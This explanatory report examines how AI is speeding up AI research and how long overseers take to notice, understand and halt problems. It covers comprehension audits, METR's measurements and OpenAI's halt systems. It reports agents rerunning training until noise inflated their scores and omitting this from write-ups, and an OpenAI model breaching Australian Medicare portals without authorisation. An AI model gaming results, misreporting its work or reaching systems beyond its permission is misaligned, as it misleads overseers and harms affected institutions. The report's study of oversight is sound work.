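Comments from people inside the companies support this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam added that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. These are individual opinions, but people who do this work are well placed to notice the change.

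A missed fault is more serious in AI research than in most software. A company can correct a faulty web page in minutes. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in research code can become part of a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect, and that removing it requires retraining the model. With a four-month cycle, the flawed model may help with research for months before a replacement is ready.

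### Using AI to review AI

A laboratory can avoid choosing between slow research and less thorough review by letting AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, Claude now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. When the company ran this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Every check in use at the time had missed these bugs, so the reviewer can catch problems that other checks miss. But the test doesn't show how many of the bugs caught by people Claude would miss, and a company would need to know that before it removed the human reviewers.

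Automated review can also help people decide what to read. If an AI reviewer flags a tenth of the 320 daily changes for human attention, and people also read a random tenth as a check, they review about 64 changes a day. They can do that carefully while each change waits less than an hour on average, and the research runs at full speed. But no person reads the other 256, so the arrangement depends on how well the AI reviewer chooses what to flag.

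Automated review is harder to trust when similar models write and review the code. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, only 9% get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 30% get past both, and adding more copies of the model doesn't help. Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that such blind spots exist. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap, but those models may share training data and methods.

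Some faults are also closer to deception than to error. In Owen and Bye's test, agents struggling to make progress repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look good. Their working notes show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. The researchers had to check every result themselves. An automated reviewer that examined all the runs might have caught this, but one that relied on the write-up would probably have approved it.

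As AI-written code improves, it has fewer faults per line but not necessarily fewer in total. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If the fault rate halved while the amount of code rose eightfold, there would be four times as many faults to find.

Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an aid but argue that it can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. That standard is reasonable, but human review wouldn't meet it either. People missed the bugs that Claude later found, and they may miss more as they read faster. People also need to understand the system to do anything else about it, which is a stronger reason to keep them involved. An AI reviewer can reject a faulty change, but its review doesn't teach anyone at the company how the system works.

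In the earlier example, the overseers took 20 days to respond. Suppose automated review cuts the time to notice a problem from ten days to one. If the staff no longer know the code and need 15 days to understand the problem instead of five, the total rises to 21 days. They could ask an AI system to explain the code, which would be faster, but they would then depend on its account when they had most reason to doubt it.

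Relying on AI may also make people worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not save a significant amount of time on average. Experienced engineers might lose less when working with tools they already know, but AI research constantly produces new methods and tools that even they have to learn.

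### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test the people responsible for a piece of research rather than the research. Independent auditors with inside access would choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it, even if it included the work of hundreds of agents.

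The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors explain what they built, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. The auditors look for signs that the team already understood the work when it approved it.

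| Aspect of the work | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the software, research process | thorough, with at least one contributor able to answer each question |
| Key findings and analysis of results | good familiarity and evidence of proper care |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | no more than is normal in the field |

The last row deals with the objection that no team could pass the audits, because nobody fully understands large neural networks. It also limits what the audits can achieve, since a team could pass by explaining its training recipe perfectly, even if nobody knew why the resulting model had started to deceive its users.

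A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back any system that depends on it until the team has shown that it understands the work. The hold covers internal use as well as public release, which matters because internal use is enough to close the research loop. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw affected systems.

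Auditors could check only a small sample. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table gives the number of audits Bodkin and colleagues calculate from this formula, and the average time auditors would take to find the first failure if they spread 17 audits evenly over each quarter.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Average time to first failure |
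|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 106 days |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 53 days |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 21 days |

Random audits would reveal a widespread loss of understanding within weeks. If only 5% of the work were affected, they would take most of a 120-day cycle to find the first failure, and by then the next model may contain other work that nobody understands. Auditors could find problems sooner by concentrating on teams that show warning signs, such as long agent sessions that no person inspected.

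Seventeen meetings a quarter would take little of a laboratory's time, so the audits would slow research mainly by changing what teams are willing to approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. A team that might have to explain any of its work can't safely approve results faster than it can understand them. If the agents produce in a day what the team needs four days to understand, the team must use them at a quarter of their capacity or add people. Human understanding would then limit the pace of research again, which would directly help overseers.

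This is also why companies might resist or weaken the audits. A laboratory with strict audits would fall behind a competitor without them, and auditors who depend on the laboratory for income or access might hesitate to fail anyone. As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues prefer compulsory outside audits by auditors the laboratory does not choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

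Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. The grading criteria are untested, and few outside experts know enough to question a leading research team. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that has no power to restrict development. It wouldn't slow development, but it could provide a first estimate of the failure rate.

The rules would also have to work as fast as the research cycle. When the only expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining staff about two months to rebuild their understanding while they continue to work on it. In the fast case estimated earlier, a research cycle takes 50 days, so the laboratory could train a new model and start using it for research before the two months ended.

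## What laboratory measurements show about the combined effect of the bottlenecks

Experiments, training runs, limited chip supplies and human review all slow AI research at the same time, so studying each one separately doesn't show how fast a laboratory moves overall. The best evidence on their combined effect comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 measuring how quickly the company's models were improving.

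### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data and question its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

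The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

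METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

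METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The pace roughly doubled while the need for human involvement remained a bottleneck. People were still closely involved throughout, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

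According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with the long waits for data centres and chip factories, because most of the chips Anthropic will use within a year are already on order or in use. But outsiders can't check the finding because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks and forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and important intermediate measures. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

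Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked out from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. This figure suggests that the unpublished evidence is consistent with the public statement.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

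If the slow steps hold research back, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates this labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. A model's capability depends on the product of the two, and training compute has been growing at its usual rate. If training compute used to supply half of all progress, the contribution from better algorithms must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, for the overall pace of progress to double. If training compute supplied only a third, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share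 of it are both uncertain.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour if compute follows its previous trend. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift must have reached about 10. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That would help far more than hiring ten times as many people, because it would also speed up work that has to happen in order. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

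The result depends heavily on METR's starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for several values of that figure, assuming that between a third and a half of past progress came from training compute.

| Overall pace, relative to before | Software progress | Labour uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (all developers' models included) | 1.6–1.8× | 2.6–3.2× |
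| 1.5× (low end of METR's interval) | 1.8–2.0× | 3.1–4.0× |
| 1.9× (METR's estimate) | 2.4–2.8× | 5.5–7.8× |
| 2.8× (high end of the interval) | 3.7–4.6× | 14–21× |

If researchers work 12 times as fast, software progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If training compute supplied half of all progress before the speedup, overall progress becomes 2.2 times as fast. This gain then shrinks as new ideas become harder to find. The bottlenecks would thus cancel most of the speedup, but the overall pace would still double.

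However, Cotra had to assume how strong the bottlenecks are to infer the uplift, so her figure of 10 doesn't measure them. The independent evidence is METR's 1.9 and the staff's 12, which fit quite different views about compute. With a 12-fold uplift, software progress would be 3.5 times as fast if ρ is 0, 3.0 times if it is −0.2 and 2.6 times if it is −0.4. These values of ρ imply very different ceilings, but METR's interval is too wide to distinguish them. Strong substitution fits less well, because with ρ at 0.5 software progress would be about 5 times as fast and the overall pace at least 3 times, just above the interval.

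### How far to trust reports of uplift

All of this relies on the staff's figure, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 experiment described by METR (2026), AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR believed developers had become faster by early 2026, but it couldn't measure the change well because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably time people running several agents at once.

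Anthropic's surveys also have weaknesses. In a May review of an earlier risk report from the company, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In spring, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from AI at about 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered that very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as speeding up everything the staff did fourfold, including meetings and thinking. He had expected AI research to speed up only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's estimate is well above his forecast, which is some reason to give the staff's reports more weight than before.

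Other guesses of how much more productive labour must be to double the speed of progress are lower than Cotra's. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall research and development would run twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Much of the gap may come from what each estimate counts. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a 3.5-fold uplift doubles the speed of software progress. Cotra's estimate is for doubling the growth of capability as a whole, including the part that comes from training compute.

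In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud avoided the problem of self-reports by randomly assigning participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

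This pilot used a single task, speeding up a script, which is the kind of work agents do best. It also compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. But it does measure how much faster people work when they get a better model, which largely determines whether the loop can sustain itself.

### Extra chips as part of the cause

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this assumption is wrong. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

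Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company also multiplies research compute by *K*, software progress becomes *K* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives about 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for the added compute, with 20% for other causes. AI's share drops below half, and compute's share is also below half.

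METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a laboratory can increase its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

If Tadepalli is right, the labour uplift is also much smaller than Cotra thinks. A 2.5-fold labour uplift is enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast if research compute grows in step with it. On Cotra's assumptions, the same speedup requires an uplift of more than 6-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A 12-fold uplift with matching compute would have made software progress 12 times as fast, far more than METR observed, so either the staff's 12-fold figure is much too high or research compute did not keep up.

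There are reasons to think that computing power for research only partly kept up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Growth at that usual rate can't explain a change in the pace of research, because the old pace already depended on it. Research would have needed faster growth than usual, so Anthropic would have had to buy more computing power or take it from customers and training runs. Both get harder the further the company goes, and Anthropic has told investors that it is short of computing power.

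AI could account for 80% of the joint effect only if research compute increased far less than labour. For example, if AI made researchers four times as productive, Anthropic could have raised research compute to only about 1.5 times its previous trend. That would be a small increase over a whole year for a company with so much to gain, so AI's share of the effect probably lies between METR's estimate and Tadepalli's.

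Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI gave it more to test, then AI was the original cause of both effects, and METR's 80% could be right. Someone deciding what to restrict needs to know something different: how fast research would go if one input were held to its earlier trend. The table shows this for *K* = 2.5, assuming that training compute used to supply a third of progress.

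| What rises above its old path | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and research compute | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| Labour only | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Research compute only | 1.5× | 1.3× |

In this example, keeping research compute on its old growth path removes more than half of the acceleration without taking any AI tools away from researchers. Tadepalli argues on this basis for regulations that restrict research compute. A freeze would slow research further, since even the old pace relied on compute that grew every year.

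The case for limiting a laboratory's total research chips is stronger because AI agents run on those chips too. A limit would force the laboratory to choose between more AI researchers and more experiments. But the laboratory would put more effort into methods for learning more from each chip, which would gradually make the limit somewhat less effective. The rule would also need an exemption for safety testing, or it would slow the overseers along with the researchers.

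### Data that would settle the dispute

A monthly record of how Anthropic divided its chips, starting before October 2025, would do much to settle the disagreement between Cotra and Tadepalli. If research compute stayed on its earlier trend while software progress sped up, the labour uplift must be large, but if research compute rose in step with researchers' output, the uplift could be modest. METR had planned to check how compute was divided between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached any conclusion.

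Laboratories may make some of this information public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also provides a first snapshot of all three at Anthropic. The compute figures would be most useful if they separated experiments, research agents and final training runs. A single snapshot can't show whether the allocation has changed.

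*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends collecting similar data, measured in money. It shows that the growth of a laboratory's research effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by the laboratory's spending on each. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on running research agents. If staff grow by 50% a year, experiment compute triples and agent compute rises tenfold, research effort grows about 2.75-fold, and experiments account for nearly two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. No public figures exist for spending on research agents.

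The method assumes that the laboratory spends its money efficiently, which is doubtful when one of its inputs, agents, is changing so quickly. It would still use a record of what Anthropic did instead of an argument about what a sensible company would have done.

### When the loop could accelerate on its own

The dispute over chips also matters for the future, because an acceleration that needs ever more chips can go only as fast as the supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with the number of people and chips held constant. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

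return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. The paper sets it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. The third quantity is about 6.5, so a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 0.65 points to Epoch AI's index. The middle quantity, the proportional increase in research effort per index point, then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is the threshold mentioned earlier.

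Each point of progress then has to produce at least one more, much as the reproduction number, *R*, has to exceed 1 in Burtsev's model. At the paper's estimate of 9%, each point produces only about 0.6 of another point.

That estimate spreads the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper dates from September, before METR's assessment. Replacing the 4 with the staff's newer figure of 12 gives 15.5%, almost exactly the threshold.

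That calculation overstates the strength of the loop for two reasons. The staff were using internal models that are probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the uplift is spread over more points. Labour is also only one input to research. If it has half the weight, a 12-fold uplift raises research effort about 3.5-fold, and the figure falls to about 8%.

However, an average since early 2025 may understate the current strength, because the last few points could have more effect than the first. If the staff's reports of 4 and 12 are comparable, uplift tripled between spring and autumn. With labour at half weight, that would meet the threshold if the models improved by less than about four points in between. The 1.8-fold labour speed-up in METR's randomised pilot amounts to about a 1.3-fold increase in research effort, which meets the threshold only if Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are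 less than two points apart. The gap is probably larger, since the minor update from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 alone added one point.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper lists other estimates of that rate.

| Efficiency gain of algorithms per year | Return to research | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
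| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, even the paper's 9% would be enough. But research effort has also grown faster since laboratories began running large numbers of agents, which lowers the return again.

METR's figure of 1.9 shows how fast Anthropic improved while it was also adding people and chips, but the condition concerns what would happen without those additions, so the figure can't settle the question by itself. If Tadepalli is right that more than a third of the acceleration came from added compute, METR's result is weaker evidence that the loop can sustain itself. The result does make it harder to believe that AI's effect on research is still negligible.

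### A jump in speed or a continuing acceleration

Anthropic's pace of progress could have doubled once and stayed there, or it could still be rising. Averages over a year barely distinguish the two. If the pace jumped to twice the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress at the old rate by October 2026. It would make the same amount if the pace started at the old rate and doubled about every six and a half months.

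| | Jump to double pace | Steadily rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the first six months | 1.0 years' worth | 0.7 years' worth |
| Progress in the next six months | 1.0 years' worth | 1.3 years' worth |
| Pace at the end of the year | 2× | 3.5× |
| Progress in the following year, if the pattern continues | 2 years' worth | 7 years' worth |

In the first year, the two cases differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, but by the second year they are very different.

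A single jump in uplift would not sustain faster progress. Suppose that doubling research effort doubles the pace of software progress, that doubling the efficiency of algorithms halves it, and that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If AI doubles research effort once and then stops getting more useful, software progress starts at twice the old pace, then falls to 1.4 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year. To hold the doubled pace for the whole year, research effort would have to rise to six times its usual level.

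On these assumptions, Cotra may allow too little for ideas getting harder. If software progress has run at twice the old pace for six months, the labour uplift she puts at 4 would have to be 12, and 36 after a year. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift close to 36. Either ideas are getting harder more slowly than assumed, or the acceleration is more recent, or extra compute caused part of it.

Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same trend before and after, could explain the results for public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that when laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, performance jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as before. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress for a long time even if AI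 does none of the research.

Even an acceleration caused by AI could be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", which happen when AI is good at improving only some of what goes into a model. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 10 times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall figure only to 1.98. Progress speeds up, then stalls as the total gain approaches a factor of two, unless AI learns to improve the other stage.

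The paper predicts the largest gains where people can check results with little effort, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. METR's index also measures well-specified tasks, so it could rise quickly during such a spurt while broader abilities improved much less. That would be only partly reassuring, because the research loop requires just the abilities useful for AI research.

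More months of index scores will help, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get nearly everything right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's randomised test may stay informative for longer because it times people doing real work. If laboratories repeated it with each new model on several kinds of task, and published how far apart the models were on the index, outsiders could see whether each further point on the index sped up research by more than the last.

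## How long people take to notice, decide and stop

Better measurements of AI research help overseers only if people act on them in time. Several events in 2026 show how long the four acts of oversight take.

Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete by itself has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. To keep progress near a planned path, overseers must respond within about 0.225 of a doubling time. If danger grows as fast as task length, they have about 27 days to respond, or about 14 if growth becomes twice as fast.

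### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The company also set short deadlines for the steps before that order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation, so the whole sequence should take about an hour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that classifiers (programs that sort activity into harmless and suspicious) inspect every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The deadlines are design targets, and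 they apply only after a classifier flags something.

In a longer stoppage, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. The 11-day pause would lengthen a 120-day research cycle by about 9% if nothing else changed.

### The Medicare breach

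Without an alert, OpenAI took about two months to notice a breach by one of its own models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On 18 June the model reached four Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had found a way to make the server run its instructions without a private account or password.

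OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records after a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

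The government then lost time too. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). A faster off switch would not have helped during the two months when nobody knew about the breach.

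### The European Commission's new powers

Regulators have been slower still. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

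That was 124 days after the powers took effect. The count starts with the law and not with an incident, so it isn't a pure response time. But an investigation is only the first step toward a decision, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this testing. Restricting sales also wouldn't stop a company from using a model in its own research.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

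A gradual speed-up in research has a less clear starting point than the Medicare breach, which happened on a known day. Anthropic has had trouble deciding when its own speed-up became large enough to matter.

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

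- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two.
- The pace is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

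In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that it had not noticed earlier.

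According to the public version, the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2. But the private version, according to Brinsa, described a figure above 2 as plausible, although Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

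Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted in a revised version that such a delay had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in a further revision that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

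| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report | 30 |
| 2 November | Anthropic says it may imminently meet the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR says the July models had plausibly crossed it | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold | 118 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a waiting period and a training delay | 138 |

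Anthropic took almost four months to say it had crossed the threshold if its July models crossed it, but only 26 days if the crossing came in mid-October. It may also have announced the crossing before it happened, since its policy lets it act on a forecast. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's published findings and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The public figures are too uncertain to date a crossing to within 27 days. If the pace of progress doubled every six and a half months, as in the steadily rising case in the previous section, it would take only about four days to rise from 1.97, the figure METR derived from the private report, to 2. But it would take almost eight months to rise from 1.3 to 3, roughly the range of uncertainty around METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The redacted evidence may narrow this range.

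Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and assessing alignment systematically. It doesn't require the company to stop. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". After the 118 days, the company had therefore noticed that it met the threshold and partly understood what that meant, but had only begun to decide what to do.

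### Which acts are fast enough

The table compares each act with the two limits. An act that fits by itself may still leave too little time for the others.

| Act | Case | Time | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI's monitors alert staff (target) | 30 minutes | both |
| Notice | OpenAI finds the Medicare breach | about 58 days | neither |
| Notice | Anthropic finds the gap in its classifier | at least 11 months | neither |
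| Understand | OpenAI staff check an alert (limit) | 30 minutes | both |
| Understand | OpenAI investigates the Medicare breach before telling Australia | about 26 days | 27 days only |
| Understand | Anthropic reports on its July models | 30 days | neither |
| Understand | METR publishes its review of that report | another 83 days | neither |
| Decide | Services Australia contacts OpenAI after the email | 12 days | both |
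| Decide | European Commission plans investigations after gaining powers | 124 days | neither |
| Take effect | OpenAI halts a job's output | 35 seconds | both |
| Take effect | OpenAI's September pause | lasted 11 days | not a delay |

Stopping a model is fast, and so is noticing and checking a problem that an automated monitor catches. Most of the delay comes from discovering what the monitors missed, working out what it means and getting another institution to act.

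The next table adds the acts together and shows how much task length would grow in the meantime.

| Response | Time | Growth at the current pace | Growth at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert, check and halt | about 1 hour | almost none | almost none |
| Medicare breach to the agency's first contact with OpenAI | 96 days | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Anthropic's July models to its statement that it had met the threshold | up to 118 days | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
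| New EU powers to planned investigations | 124 days | 2.0-fold | 4.2-fold |

Only OpenAI's internal sequence meets the limit for steering. At the current pace, the other three take less than 173 days, so steering would be possible in principle but with little room for error. Beyond 173 days, no strength of correction works. At twice the pace, that maximum drops to 87 days, and all three exceed it.

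Anthropic's threshold is meant as an early warning, so the easier test for a single stop is a fairer way to judge it. A response that takes 118 days can still come in time if it starts at about half the dangerous level, or at about a quarter of that level if the pace is twice as fast. Nobody has established where the danger begins, so whether a doubled rate of progress is that far below it is a matter of judgement.

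Adding reviewers can't always shorten the time it takes to understand a risk. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found the evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion, partly because further evaluations had come in and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field of research. Evidence of that kind accumulates only while people use the model.

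### Why task length is a poor measure of danger

The 27-day limit depends on treating task length as a measure of danger. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of those five would, by luck, solve either at most one or at least four of them 37.5% of the time. A measured doubling of task length at this level could therefore be mostly noise.

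The growth rate also depends on the choice of models. In Anthropic's own examples, task length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. It doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Using the first year's rate would cut the limit from 27 days to 18.

Danger also depends on what a model tends to do and what it can reach. OpenAI's research model became more dangerous in September when it gained internet access, although it could not do longer tasks than before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. If those safeguards improve quickly enough, the danger could stay level even as models become able to do longer tasks.

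Another problem is that the steering rule applies to a lead over the planned path, whereas task length measures the level of capability. If overseers planned for task length to double every four months and it did, they would have nothing to correct. In the slowest example from Burtsev's model, a lead takes about 990 days to double and overseers have about 223 days, enough for every complete response in the table above. The 27 days apply only if a lead grows as fast as capability, which requires fairly strong feedback.

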